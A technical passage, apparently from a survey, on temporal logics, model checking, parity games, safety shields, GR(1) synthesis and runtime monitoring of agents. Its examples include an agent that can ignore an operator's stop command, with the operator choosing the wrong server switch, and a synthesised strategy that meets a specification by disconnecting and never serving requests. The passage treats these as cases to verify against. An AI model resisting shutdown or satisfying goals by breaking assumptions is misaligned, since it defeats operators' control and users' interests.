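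### What the μ-calculus adds, and where it stops

CTL* contains both LTL and CTL, and Bradfield and Walukiewicz report that translating it into the μ-calculus never needs more than two alternating fixed points. CTL* still cannot express some simple requirements. "CTL* and ECTL* as fragments of the modal μ-calculus" (Dam, 1994) gives the example of a condition that must hold at all even moments of every path and may or may not hold at the odd ones. In the μ-calculus this is νX.(ok ∧ □□X). A designer might want it for an agent that strictly alternates turns with its environment, when the condition applies only to the agent's turns. In practice you can usually add a proposition "agent's turn" to the model and write G(agent's turn → ok), so this limitation matters mainly when you can't change the model.

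The μ-calculus also has limits, which David Janin and Igor Walukiewicz identified in 1996 by comparing it with monadic second-order logic, a much richer language that can name individual states and quantify over states and sets of states. The comparison depends on bisimulation. *Complexity Results for Modal Logic with Recursion via Translations and Tableaux* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2024) defines a bisimulation as a pairing of states from two systems in which paired states satisfy the same atomic propositions, and every step from one can be matched by a step from the other so that the resulting states are also paired. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation pairs them.

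The μ-calculus is bisimulation-invariant, meaning that bisimilar states satisfy the same formulas. The Janin–Walukiewicz theorem shows, conversely, that every bisimulation-invariant monadic second-order formula about a state is equivalent to a μ-calculus formula. Every bisimulation-invariant logic within monadic second-order logic, including CTL and CTL*, can therefore be translated into the μ-calculus. *Temporal Logics, Automata and the Modal μ-Calculus* lists similar results for smaller logics. On linear models, LTL has the same expressive power as first-order logic, which can quantify over points but not over sets of points. CTL* has the same expressive power as the bisimulation-invariant part of a logic that restricts set quantifiers to path-like sets.

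The theorem implies that the μ-calculus cannot express properties that depend on counting or identity. Bradfield and Walukiewicz mention that no formula can state that a step is a loop, that two steps lead to the same state, or that a state has only one step with a given label. A formula therefore cannot require that an agent have two separate recovery routes from every failure if the routes look alike, because a state with one route is bisimilar to a state with two identical copies of it. The requirement is easy to write if the routes carry different labels, such as "restart" and "restore from backup". The theorem does not give a general test for expressibility, since no algorithm can decide whether a given monadic second-order formula respects bisimulation.

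### The cost of translating CTL*

CTL translates almost directly into the μ-calculus. For example, E(p U q) becomes μX.(q ∨ (p ∧ ◇X)), and the length grows only linearly. LTL is harder to translate because the μ-calculus has no quantifier over paths. The standard method that Bradfield and Walukiewicz describe builds a Büchi automaton that accepts the sequences violating the LTL formula, turns the automaton into a μ-calculus formula that is true when some path violates the LTL formula, and negates the result.

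Translating LTL formulas into the μ-calculus probably requires an exponential increase in length. A system with one state and a loop for every action has every possible sequence of actions as a run, so an LTL formula about actions holds there only if it is valid. Deciding validity for LTL is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. But evaluating a μ-calculus formula on a single state is easy. A translation that was always short and quick to compute would therefore let a computer solve all those problems quickly, which almost nobody believes possible.

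Dam's translation starts directly from CTL*. It splits a formula into what must hold now and what must hold at the next step, and repeats this until the same combinations return, which gives a finite graph called a tableau. An infinite path through the tableau can postpone an "eventually" forever, so Dam uses nested least and greatest fixed points to exclude such paths. In the worst case, the result is doubly exponential in the length of the original formula, and 2 to the power 2ⁿ already exceeds four billion at n = 5. Dam hoped that many practical formulas would stay manageable and gave a condition under which the growth is only singly exponential. For ECTL*, an extension that uses Büchi automata in place of LTL formulas, the paper reports linear time in its abstract but a single exponential in its conclusion.

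The results above concern the propositional μ-calculus defined earlier. Cranen, Groote and Reniers (2010), in *A linear translation from LTL to the first-order modal µ-calculus*, agree that existing translations of LTL and CTL\* are at least exponential, but report a linear one from LTL into a first-order extension, in which fixed-point variables can carry data. Their follow-up, *A linear translation from CTL\* to the first-order modal μ-calculus* (2011), makes the same claim for CTL\* in its title. When Groote and de Vink (2026), in *A Comprehensive History of μCRL and mCRL2*, write that every CTL\* formula has a linear translation into the modal μ-calculus, they mean the version with data that the mCRL2 tools use. These claims do not conflict with Dam's figure, because the target language is different.

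Data also adds expressive power. With a counter n, the requirement that refunds never outnumber approvals becomes

$$\nu X(n{:}\,\mathbb{Z}=0).\big([\mathit{approve}]X(n+1)\wedge[\mathit{refund}](n>0\wedge X(n-1))\wedge[\mathit{other}]X(n)\big)$$

A propositional formula can track only a fixed number of unused approvals. The pattern comes from Groote and de Vink, who use the actions "up" and "down". Their formula prevents the downs from outnumbering the ups, although their introductory sentence reverses the inequality. They also report that analyses of real systems regularly involve formulas of hundreds of lines, with a dozen or so parameters.

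### Linear time against branching time

The theorems establish what each logic can express, but not which properties are worth expressing. Lamport opened the dispute over that second question in 1980, arguing that linear time suits concurrent programs better because what matters is the execution that actually occurs. Allen Emerson and Joseph Halpern replied in 1986 that branching time shouldn't be judged by the weakness of particular logics, and that CTL* can express both linear-time and branching-time properties. Moshe Vardi argued for linear time again in 2001, saying that engineers find CTL unintuitive and that linear time fits better with simulation and with verifying a system part by part.

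The best argument for linear time, at least for agents, follows from the deletion argument. If a model contains all the real agent's runs, every LTL guarantee proved on the model also holds for the agent, even if the model contains unrealistic runs too. AG EF ok may not carry over in this way. Recovery always remains possible in model A, but the proof doesn't apply to an agent with the wrong password, which can never take the step from R to N. Logs don't help much with checking AG EF ok either. A finished log can show that an LTL safety property failed, but a log in which the agent never recovered doesn't show that it couldn't have.

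The best argument for branching time is that designers need to know whether a system can reach a state from which it can never recover. Model A fails the LTL formula G F ok because of the run on which every repair fails. A design with no working repair routine also fails G F ok, but only Model A satisfies AG EF ok. In a finite system where every step has a fixed positive probability, AG EF ok holds at the initial state exactly when the system is ok infinitely often with probability one. If AG EF ok holds, there is some number of steps within which the system has at least a fixed positive chance of recovering from every reachable state, so the probability that it never recovers is zero.

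Dam, writing about the μ-calculus, still held that computation paths are the best way to describe most interesting temporal properties. That seems right for the promises an agent makes to its users. AG EF ok is more useful for inspecting a design, provided someone has checked that the system can actually take the steps the formula relies on. The probabilistic argument also assumes that chance decides which step comes next. If another agent decides, "possible" may mean only "possible if that agent cooperates".

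### What an agent can bring about

Singh describes this problem for planning in *Applying the Mu-Calculus in Planning and Reasoning about Action*. An agent chooses an action, but the outcome also depends on what other agents and the environment do at the same time. Requiring success on all runs is too strong a test of a good action, since it includes runs on which the agent acts foolishly later, while requiring success on some run is too weak, since even a bad action can succeed by luck. Singh objects that AG EF p doesn't make clear what the agent is planning and what the environment happens to contribute.

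Singh's solution is a one-step operator C. Cp holds if there is an action that the agent knows it can perform and knows will make p true, whatever the others do meanwhile. With Kp for "the agent knows p", the two basic kinds of goal are fixed points:

- The agent can achieve p: μZ.(Kp ∨ CZ).
- The agent can maintain p: νZ.(Kp ∧ CZ).

Achieving p takes a bounded number of actions, while maintaining it may take infinitely many. In Singh's example, the agent takes action a, then b or c depending on where a has led, and then starts again. Such a plan is a graph with loops, because a fixed list of actions could not react to the outcome or go on forever. Being able to maintain p is weaker than AG p, which requires p to hold even if the agent makes no effort, but stronger than EG p, which requires only that there is some run on which p always holds.

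Because goals are formulas, one goal can contain another. If M is the formula for maintaining p, then μY.(KM ∨ CY) expresses the goal "reach a state where the agent can maintain p". An agent that has to bring a server back up and then keep it up has a goal of this form.

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) extends the idea to groups. In *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability*, Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues (2023) describe its main construct, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ, as meaning that group A has a strategy to enforce γ. The operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ replaces the path quantifiers A and E of CTL, and ATL* does the same for CTL*. The paper suggests writing functional requirements as abilities of authorized users and security requirements as inabilities of everyone else. For example, ¬⟨⟨attacker⟩⟩F leak means that the attacker has no strategy that guarantees a leak. This formula still allows leaks that depend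 on luck or an operator's mistake, so a cautious designer would want the stronger AG ¬leak.

The alternating-time μ-calculus has an operator for what a group of agents can force in one step, and it uses fixed points to express longer-term abilities. *Efficient Model Checking for the Alternating-Time μ-Calculus via Effectivity Frames* (Hausmann, Humml and colleagues, 2025) defines it on models in which all agents move at once and their moves together determine the next state. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩○φ means that group C has a joint move after which φ holds, whatever the others do. "C can keep p true forever" is νX.(p ∧ ⟨⟨C⟩⟩○X), and "C can make p true infinitely often" is νX.μY.((p ∧ ⟨⟨C⟩⟩○X) ∨ ⟨⟨C⟩⟩○Y). *The Alternating-Time μ-Calculus With Disjunctive Explicit Strategies* (Humml, Schröder and Pattinson, 2023) notes that this calculus is strictly more expressive than ATL and can express properties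 such as fairness. It also contains ATL*.

### "The operator can always stop the agent"

In this example, an agent is either working or stopped. While it works, the operator can either wait or press stop, and the agent can comply with a stop command or ignore it. Once the agent stops, it never resumes work.

| Operator's move | Next state if the agent complies | Next state if the agent ignores |
|---|---|---|
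| Press stop | stopped | working |
| Wait | working | working |

"A stop is always possible" is AG EF stopped, or νX.((μY.(stopped ∨ ◇Y)) ∧ □X). It holds, because from the working state one combination of moves leads to a stop. "The operator can always stop the agent" replaces ◇ with the operator's ability:

$$\nu X.\big((\mu Y.(\mathit{stopped}\vee\langle\langle \mathit{operator}\rangle\rangle{\bigcirc}Y))\wedge\Box X\big)$$

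The inner iteration starts with the stopped state. It would add the working state only if one of the operator's moves led to a stop against both of the agent's moves, and neither does. So the formula fails while the agent is working. If you redesign the button to cut the power whatever the agent does, both entries in the first row become "stopped", the iteration adds the working state in round two, and the formula holds.

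In the original design, the operator and the agent together can enforce a stop. For a group that includes everyone, "can enforce" means "is possible", and for the empty group it means "is inevitable". CTL's E and A are therefore the two extreme cases of ATL's ability modality, and neither describes an operator facing an agent that may not cooperate. CTL* isn't enough either, because, as Bradfield and Walukiewicz point out, it cannot express properties about repeatedly choosing a reply to each input so that the whole sequence turns out well. The ordinary μ-calculus can express them if the players take turns and a proposition marks whose turn it is. With "op" true where the operator moves, the operator's ability to stop the agent is μY.(stopped ∨ (op ∧ ◇Y) ∨ (¬op ∧ □Y)).

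The formula does not specify how long stopping may take or whether the agent can restart itself. An immediate stop can be specified as AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩○stopped. A lasting stop can be specified with Singh's nested goal, which in ATL is AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G stopped. This means the operator can always reach a state from which they can keep the agent stopped.

A harder problem is that the basic semantics lets the operator's move depend on the true state of the system, which the operator may not know. Suppose the agent runs on one of two servers, each with its own switch, and can move between them at every step. In every state one of the switches works, so the formula holds. But an operator who cannot see where the agent is may choose the wrong switch every time. Singh's logical operator C handles this case correctly because it requires a single action that the operator knows will work.

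Other guarantees depend on third parties. Humml and colleagues add logical operators for what a group can enforce if certain other parties choose from a named set of moves, such as "the operator can stop the agent if the hosting platform either revokes its credentials or kills the process". The operator needs a single move that works whichever option the platform takes, which is stricter than having a suitable move for each.

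ATL* also cannot require two agents to follow the same strategy, which is normal when they are copies of one policy. *Reasoning About Strategies* (Mogavero, Murano and colleagues, 2017) studies Strategy Logic, which can express this requirement because it has variables for strategies and can assign one variable to several agents. Checking its formulas takes far more computation than checking those of ATL*.

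### Leaks and the comparison of runs

Suppose an agent answers one customer's question with yes or no, and must not reveal whether another customer has a medical flag on file. An agent that always answers yes leaks nothing, and neither does one that always answers no. A third agent answers yes exactly when the flag is set, so its answer reveals the flag. Each of its runs is also a run of one of the harmless agents, because the first can produce "flag set, yes" and the second can produce "flag not set, no". Any LTL formula that both harmless agents satisfy is therefore also true of the leaking agent.

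No single run contains the leak. It lies in the difference between two runs that have the same question and different secrets. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named requirements on whole sets of runs hyperproperties. One way to write this one, with variables π and π′ for runs, is

$$\forall\pi\,\forall\pi'.\;\mathbf{G}(\mathit{question}_\pi\leftrightarrow \mathit{question}_{\pi'})\rightarrow\mathbf{G}(\mathit{answer}_\pi\leftrightarrow \mathit{answer}_{\pi'})$$

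CTL* and the μ-calculus can refer to more than one run, but in general they cannot compare two runs step by step. To check a requirement about pairs of runs, you can instead model two copies of the agent moving in step. Each run of the combined system represents two runs of the original, so an ordinary LTL formula can compare them. If the original system has n states, the combined system has up to n² states.

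## Algorithms that check a formula or construct a compliant strategy

Checking an LTL formula on a model reduces to searching a graph for a certain kind of cycle, whether the model contains one agent or two copies moving in step. Moshe Vardi and Pierre Wolper published the method in 1986. Model A, in which a failed repair leads back to the degraded state, is large enough to show every step.

### Checking LTL with an automaton

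Suppose the requirement is G F ok. The checker first negates it, which gives F G ¬ok, meaning that from some point on, ok never holds again. Model A satisfies the requirement exactly when none of its runs satisfies the negation.

The next step turns the negation into a Büchi automaton. Such an automaton accepts an infinite trace if it can read the trace in a way that passes through an accepting state infinitely often. For F G ¬ok, two states are enough:

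| State | On reading "ok" | On reading "not ok" |
|---|---|---|
| waiting (initial) | stay waiting | stay waiting, or become committed |
| committed (accepting) | no move | stay committed |

Becoming committed means guessing that the system will never be ok again. If the guess is wrong, that reading of the trace gets stuck, but a reading that commits later may still succeed.

The checker then forms the product of the model and the automaton. The product's states are pairs such as (D, waiting), and in each step the automaton reads the trace entry of the state the model is leaving. From (N, waiting), the product can go to (D, waiting), then (R, committed), then (D, committed) and back to (R, committed). The last two pairs form a cycle through an accepting state. The checker drops the automaton's half of each pair and returns N, D, R, D, R, …, the run on which every repair fails, as the counterexample.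 Because the product is finite, every violated LTL formula has a counterexample that consists of a finite beginning followed by a loop.

In model B, where a failed repair goes to a person, a committed automaton gets stuck within a few steps because the system always returns to N. The product has no accepting cycle, so G F ok holds.

For a formula of length ℓ, the automaton can have up to $2^{O(\ell)}$ states, and the cycle search takes time proportional to the size of the product. LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete, so nobody expects an algorithm that avoids exponential growth for every formula. In practice, formulas are usually short, and the size of the model is the bigger problem. Ten tools with four possible conditions each give more than a million combinations. Many checkers therefore build the product as they search it and stop at the first accepting cycle.

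Checking a CTL formula requires no automaton, because each part of the formula is either true or false in a given state. The checker works from the innermost part outwards and labels the states where each part holds. For AG EF ok, it computes the same two fixed points as before, first for EF ok and then for AG. The running time is proportional to the length of the formula times the size of the model. The same procedure can't handle F G ok, because G ok is true on some runs from N and false on others, which a label on N couldn't record.

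CTL model checking takes less computation than LTL model checking, but its evidence of failure is less convenient. If AG EF ok fails, a single path doesn't prove it, because one must also show that no continuation from the path's last state reaches ok. Model checking for CTL* is PSPACE-complete, as it is for LTL.

### Checking the μ-calculus as a game

Nested fixed points need a different kind of search. Hofmann and Rueß use the standard translation into a parity game, where each position consists of a state and a formula. The proponent tries to show that the formula holds in that state, and the opponent tries to show that it doesn't.

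| Formula | Who moves | Next position |
|---|---|---|
| φ ∨ ψ | proponent | same state, with φ or ψ |
| φ ∧ ψ | opponent | same state, with φ or ψ |
| ◇φ | proponent | any next state, with φ |
| □φ | opponent | any next state, with φ |
| μX.φ or νX.φ | no choice | same state, with φ |
| X | no choice | same state, with the fixed point that binds X |
| p | play ends | the proponent wins if p is true there |

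The game for "recovery is inevitable", μY.(ok ∨ □Y), starts in state D of model A. The proponent would lose at once by choosing ok, which is false in D, so it chooses □Y. The opponent moves to R. The proponent chooses □Y again, the opponent moves back to D, and these moves repeat forever.

Each fixed point gets a priority, which is even for ν and odd for μ. An outer fixed point gets a larger priority than any fixed point inside it that a play can pass on the way back to the outer one. All choices have priority 0. The proponent wins an infinite play if the largest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. In the example, the play keeps returning to a μ, so the opponent wins and the formula is false in D. If the μ were a ν, the proponent would win the same play.

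Formulas with true alternation show why the largest recurring priority determines the winner. One example is νX.μY.((fault ∧ ◇X) ∨ ◇Y), which means "some run has infinitely many faults". Hofmann and Rueß's numbering gives the ν priority 4 and the μ priority 3. Each return to X leads straight into the μ-formula, so a play that returns to X infinitely often also passes the μ infinitely often. The proponent still wins such a play, because only finitely many steps separate one fault from the next, and μ permits finite postponement. But if the play stops returning to X and cycles through Y forever, the proponent has postponed the next fault indefinitely. Then 3 is the largest recurring priority, and the opponent wins. The inner fixed point starts afresh whenever the play returns to the outer one, so the outermost fixed point that keeps recurring must determine the winner.

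A player can also lose from a winning position without ever leaving the winning positions. In state R of model A, the proponent of "recovery is possible", μY.(ok ∨ ◇Y), can win by moving to N. The proponent can also still win after moving to D, and after moving from D back to R. But a proponent who alternates between R and D forever never recovers and so loses, even though recovery remains possible throughout. Hofmann and Rueß use a similar two-state example to show that a winning strategy needs more than moves that keep victory possible.

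From every position, one of the players can force a win with a strategy that depends only on the current position. A model checker can therefore return a strategy with its verdict. To verify the strategy, you delete the moves it doesn't use and look for a reachable cycle whose largest priority favours the other player. If there is none, the strategy wins. Hofmann and Rueß extended ordinary fixed-point iteration to produce these strategies, so that a small verified program can check the output of a large unverified model checker.

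### The cost of solving parity games

Because either player's strategy can serve as a short proof that a computer can check quickly, solving parity games is in both NP and co-NP. Allen Emerson and Charanjit Jutla asked in 1991 whether an algorithm could find the winner in polynomial time. For most of the next 25 years, the running times of the known algorithms were exponential or only slightly better. In 2017, Calude, Jain and colleagues, in *Deciding Parity Games in Quasipolynomial Time*, came much closer. For n positions and m priorities, their bound, as Dumitriu (2022) writes it, is

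$$O\big(n^{\log m + 6}\big)$$

With logarithms to base 2, the exponent is 8 for 4 priorities and only 16 for 1,024. *An Ordered Approach to Solving Parity Games in Quasi Polynomial Time* (Fearnley, Jain and colleagues, 2017) reduced the memory to a nearly linear amount and gave a first implementation. It also proved lower bounds that match the original algorithm's running time, so a better analysis couldn't show that algorithm to be polynomial.

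No polynomial-time algorithm appears to have been established since. Van der Heijden (2025), in *Attractors Is All You Need*, claims one that takes O(n²(n + e)) time on a game with n nodes and e edges, but the algorithm as printed gives the wrong answer on a small game. In that paper, Even wins a play if the lowest priority that recurs forever is even, and Odd wins if it is odd. Suppose node p (priority 1) leads to q (priority 2), q leads to r (priority 2) or s (priority 0), r leads back to q, and s leads back to p. Odd chooses at q. Even wins every play, because either s recurs and the lowest priority is 0, or the play ends up alternating between q and r and the lowest is 2. The algorithm starts from p, the only node with an odd priority, and finds that Odd can force a return to p from every node. It would discard p only if Even could force the play from p into s, which Odd can prevent by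 going to r. So it keeps p and awards all four nodes to Odd, although Odd can return to p only through s, which has a lower, even priority.

The worst-case bounds have had little influence on which algorithm people use. Groote and de Vink call a much older recursive algorithm the most efficient in practice. It starts with the nodes of highest priority and the player whom that priority favours. It sets aside these nodes and every node from which that player can force the play to reach them, then solves the smaller game that remains. If the other player wins from no node in the smaller game, the favoured player wins from every node in the original game. Otherwise, the other player wins from the nodes they won in the smaller game and from every node where they can force the play into those. The algorithm removes all these nodes and solves the rest of the original game. Its worst-case running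 time is exponential, but Benerecetti, Dell'Erba and Mogavero (2025) report that the hard examples people have constructed for it are still not relevant in practice.

Games about what groups of agents can force are larger. For the alternating-time μ-calculus, Hausmann and colleagues note that evaluating a group's one-step ability directly takes time exponential in the number of agents, because the checker must consider every combination of their moves. They tried computing in advance, for each state, which sets of next states each group can enforce. On large systems, this often saved more time later than it took.

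### How mCRL2 does it

The mCRL2 toolset constructs a parity game from equations. It first rewrites the model as a linear process, a list of rules that each consist of a condition, an action and the action's effect on the data. It then combines this list with the μ-calculus formula into a parameterised Boolean equation system, a sequence of fixed-point equations over true-or-false variables that can carry data.

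For inevitable recovery on model A, the equations need one variable per state:

$$Y_N = \mathit{true},\qquad Y_D = Y_R,\qquad Y_R = Y_N \wedge Y_D$$

The last two equations hold whether $Y_D$ and $Y_R$ are both true or both false. Under μ the solver takes the smaller solution, so recovery isn't inevitable from D or R. In model B, $Y_R = Y_N \wedge Y_H$ and $Y_H = Y_N$, so the only solution makes every variable true.

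Parameters save the modeller from writing a separate equation for each value of the data. Suppose an agent hands over after the third failed repair, and n counts the failures. The requirement that it always recovers or hands over becomes

$$\mu Y(n{:}\,\mathbb{N}) = (n\ge 3)\vee Y(n+1)$$

starting from Y(0). The tool substitutes concrete values and gets Y(0) = Y(1), Y(1) = Y(2), Y(2) = Y(3) and Y(3) = true, so the formula holds. Without the limit on repairs, the substitution would go on forever.

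Once values have been substituted for the data parameters, the equations are a parity game in another notation. The proponent chooses at each ∨, the opponent chooses at each ∧, and the order and type of the equations determine the priorities. Before substituting, the tools simplify the equations, for example by removing parameters that never change. Groote and de Vink explain that equations can be simplified more than a model can, because simplification only has to preserve the value of the initial variable.

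Reportedly, mCRL2 can explore more than 10⁵ states a second on some models, and explicit state spaces can now reach about 10¹⁰ states, which would take roughly a day to explore at that rate. Symbolic methods store whole sets of states as compact decision diagrams, and have solved equation systems with well over 10⁵⁰ variables for real designs. When a formula fails, the tool returns an evidence graph, which is often more complicated than the initial path and loop that make up an LTL counterexample. For a formula about a player's winning strategy, the graph is a tree with a reply to each possible move by the other player.

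Models written in other languages can be translated into mCRL2. *Modelling Shared-Space Coordination in mCRL2* (Reuther and Jacquet, 2026) translates a language whose agents communicate only by adding, reading and removing items in a shared space. It models the space as a separate process, so a formula can refer to the space's contents as well as to the agents' actions.

### Computing where an agent can stay safe

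Model checking takes the agent's behaviour as given. Synthesis constructs the behaviour, and for safety it needs only one new operator, the controllable predecessor. CPre(X) is the set of states in which the agent has an action whose possible outcomes all lie in X:

$$\mathrm{CPre}(X)=\{s \mid \exists a\;\forall s'\in \mathrm{next}(s,a):\; s'\in X\}$$

Here next(s, a) is the set of states that can follow when the agent takes action a in state s. CPre is the one-step ability operator of the alternating-time μ-calculus for a group with one member.

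In the following game, an agent maintains a database. The agent chooses the action and the environment chooses the outcome.

| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| B (backed up) | wait | B |
| B | edit | U |
| U (changes not backed up) | back up | B, U |
| U | upgrade | B, T |
| T (upgrade in trouble) | retry | B, L |
| T | roll back | U, L |
| L (data lost) | wait | L |

Only L is unsafe. The largest set of states in which the agent can remain safe is νX.(safe ∧ CPre(X)), and the iteration starts from all four states. The first round removes L. The second removes T, because both actions in T might lead to L. The third removes nothing, because the agent can wait in B and can back up in U, so the result is {B, U}.

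State T is itself safe, but an agent in T can stay out of L only by luck. Replacing CPre(X) with ◇X would keep T in the set, and replacing it with □X would leave the set empty.

### From the safe set to a shield

The permitted actions in each state of the safe set are those whose possible outcomes all stay in the set. The agent may edit or wait in B, but in U it may only back up. An upgrade from U leads to B or T, so it never loses data immediately, but it could let the environment force a loss later.

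A program that enforces this list is called a shield. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues proposed shields for reinforcement learning in 2018. Their shield can either offer the learner only the permitted actions or let it choose freely and replace a forbidden choice before it takes effect. The learner can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the safety argument doesn't depend on how it chooses. If the system starts in the safe set, every permitted action keeps it there, and every state in the set has at least one permitted action.

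The shield also blocks only actions after which the environment could reach a state outside the safe set, where the agent can no longer guarantee safety. A filter this simple can't enforce liveness. The shield permits an agent to wait in B forever. If the task is to edit the database, waiting never makes the task impossible, but the agent never completes it either. The same problem arises in the parity game, where the proponent can stay in winning positions forever and still lose.

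The guarantee depends on the table listing every outcome. If a backup can corrupt the database, the table must include L as another possible next state from U. The iteration then removes U from the safe set as well, and next removes the action "edit" from B, so the only safe policy is to wait. The shield also needs the correct current state. If the agent's state estimate wrongly includes a backup of its changes, the shield will give it the wrong list of permitted actions.

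### Synthesis from LTL and the GR(1) fragment

General LTL synthesis takes a formula about the agent's outputs and the environment's inputs. It either constructs a strategy that satisfies the formula whatever the environment does, or reports that none exists. For example, no strategy can guarantee "no data change before approval, and approval comes", because the environment can withhold approval.

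The usual method turns the formula into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, converts that into an equivalent deterministic automaton, and solves the resulting parity game. The conversion is needed because a nondeterministic automaton may have to guess what happens later. An automaton for F G ok, for example, has to guess when the last outage is over. In model checking the search can match the guess to the rest of the run, but in a game the environment could wait for the guess and then cause one more outage, so an agent that could have kept the outages finite would still lose. The first automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, and making it deterministic can add a second exponential increase. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that LTL synthesis is complete for doubly exponential time, so every algorithm needs that much time for some formulas.

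Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar proposed a cheaper fragment in 2006, called GR(1), for "generalized reactivity of rank 1". Apart from initial conditions and rules about which steps each side may take, its formulas have the form

$$(\mathbf{GF}a_1\wedge\dots\wedge\mathbf{GF}a_k)\rightarrow(\mathbf{GF}g_1\wedge\dots\wedge\mathbf{GF}g_l)$$

If the environment makes each assumption a true infinitely often, the agent must make each guarantee g true infinitely often. For one assumption and one guarantee, the set of states from which the agent can win is

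$$\nu Z.\mu Y.\nu X.\big((g\wedge \mathrm{CPre}(Z))\vee \mathrm{CPre}(Y)\vee(\neg a\wedge \mathrm{CPre}(X))\big)$$

- The outer ν, with Z, makes success repeatable. Whenever g holds, the agent must be able to move to a state from which it can reach g again.
- The μ, with Y, forces progress. Each time a is true and g isn't, the agent must get strictly closer to g, which can happen only finitely often before it arrives.
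- The inner ν, with X, permits waiting. While a is false the agent needn't get any closer, and if a stays false forever, the assumption has failed and the agent has met its obligation.

In parity-game terms, states with g have priority 2, other states with a have priority 1, and the rest have priority 0. With several guarantees, the agent pursues them in rotation. A direct evaluation for one assumption and one guarantee computes CPre at most about N³ times in a game with N states. N can be exponential in the number of propositions, so GR(1) synthesis still requires a lot of computation when a specification has many propositions, but it avoids the second exponential.

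### Strategies that win by breaking the assumptions

An implication is true whenever its left side is false, and a synthesis algorithm does not distinguish between satisfying it this way and satisfying it by making the right side true. Suppose an agent forwards requests to an outside service. The assumption is that the service is online infinitely often, and the guarantee is that the agent gets requests served infinitely often.

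| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| waiting (online) | send | served, waiting |
| waiting | disconnect | offline |
| served (online) | continue | waiting |
| offline | stay | offline |

The first round of the iteration for Y adds "served", where the guarantee holds, and "offline", where the assumption stays false. The second round adds "waiting", because the agent can disconnect from there. Sending wouldn't justify adding it, since the service might stay online and leave the agent waiting each time. The algorithm therefore reports that the agent can win from every state. Its strategy is to disconnect as soon as a request is waiting, which satisfies the formula without serving anybody.

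The designer here left out the assumption that repeated sending eventually works. The tool reports this problem only if you delete "disconnect" from the table, because the agent can then no longer win from "waiting".

One remedy is to inspect the specification before synthesis. Uri Klein and Pnueli suggested in 2010 that the assumptions should be "well-separated", meaning that the agent cannot force the environment to violate them. The example fails this test because the agent can use "disconnect". Designers can also word assumptions to cover only things outside the agent's control, such as whether the service is running, rather than whether the agent is connected to it. They should keep safety requirements such as "no data change before approval" outside the implication. Otherwise, an outage that the agent didn't cause would release the agent from those requirements too.

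In 2019, Rupak Majumdar, Piterman and Anne-Kathrin Schmuck changed the synthesis problem to require a strategy that always leaves the environment able to fulfil its assumptions. They compute this strategy using four nested fixed points instead of three, with the same asymptotic complexity. Under this requirement, the agent in the example may not disconnect, and sending guarantees nothing, so the algorithm finds no strategy from "waiting", which reveals the missing assumption.

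## Theorems on what a finite observation can establish

Model checking and synthesis both require a model of the system, and for many deployed agents no trustworthy model exists. A monitor needs no model because it reads the run as it unfolds, and it works even when nobody can inspect the system's internals. But it observes only the run so far, so any final verdict must be correct for every possible continuation.

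A finite observation is enough to refute a safety property. Once an agent has issued a refund without approval, G(refund → approved) is false on that run whatever happens later. No monitor can refute G(failure → F repaired), which requires that every failure is eventually repaired. If a monitor rejected a run after k steps, the run could still continue with a repair and no further failures, which would satisfy the requirement. A monitor can't confirm the requirement either, because the next step may bring a failure that is never repaired.

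### Which formulas allow a verdict

*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) classifies finite prefixes of runs by whether their infinite continuations satisfy a formula. A prefix is bad if no continuation satisfies the formula and good if every continuation does. It is ugly if no finite extension of it is good or bad, so further monitoring cannot reach a verdict. A formula is monitorable if it has no ugly prefix.

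| Formula | Can a monitor confirm it? | Can a monitor refute it? | Monitorable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(refund → approved) | never | yes, at the first unapproved refund | yes |
| F report | yes, when the report arrives | never | yes |
| ¬change U approved | yes, when approval comes | yes, if a change comes first | yes |
| G F ok | never | never | no |
| G(failure → F repaired) | never | never | no |

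Every safety property is monitorable. If a prefix has no bad extension, then no continuation can violate the property, because every violating run has a bad prefix, and so the prefix is good. The same argument with "good" and "bad" swapped covers co-safety properties such as F report, because every run that satisfies a co-safety property has a good prefix.

Being monitorable is a weak guarantee, though. To show that the class also contains other properties, Bauer and colleagues use the formula ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ G p. If p means "working", q means "waiting" and r means "done", the formula requires the agent either to work or wait until it is done, or to work forever. While the monitor is undecided, a verdict always remains possible, because "done" would make the prefix good and a crash, in which none of the three holds, would make it bad. But an agent that waits forever violates the formula,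 and the monitor never reports the violation.

Bauer and colleagues build the monitor from Büchi automata, which are also used in LTL model checking. They construct one automaton for the formula and one for its negation, and mark the states from which each can still accept some infinite continuation. As the monitor reads the run, it tracks the states that each automaton could be in. If no marked state remains for the formula, the run has violated it. If none remains for the negation, the run has satisfied the formula. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive". A single deterministic machine that does this can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, so their implementation instead updates the sets of possible states as the run proceeds.

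This construction reports a violation at the earliest possible step. A monitor that follows the syntax of the formula may report it later or not at all. G p, G(p ∨ X false) and G(p ∨ F false) are equivalent on infinite runs, since "false" never holds. When p fails, a syntax-driven monitor reports a violation of the first formula at once and of the second one step later. It never reports a violation of the third, because it keeps checking whether "false" holds at a later step.

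### Four verdicts on an unfinished run

"Inconclusive" hides a difference that matters to an operator, because an agent with no open failure gets the same verdict as one that has been down for an hour. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, take a finer set of four verdicts from earlier work on runtime verification and apply it to the tool calls of language-model agents. For a formula φ and the run so far, u:

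- φ is permanently satisfied if u and all its finite extensions satisfy φ.
- φ is permanently violated if u and all its finite extensions violate φ.
- φ is currently satisfied if u satisfies φ but some extension violates it.
- φ is currently violated if u violates φ but some extension satisfies it.

The monitor evaluates φ on u as if the run ended there. The table below applies this to G(failure → F repaired) on five steps of model A, where "failure" is true in D and "repaired" is true in N.

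| Step | State | Is a failure open? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N | no | currently satisfied |
| 2 | D | yes | currently violated |
| 3 | R | yes | currently violated |
| 4 | N | no | currently satisfied |
| 5 | D | yes | currently violated |

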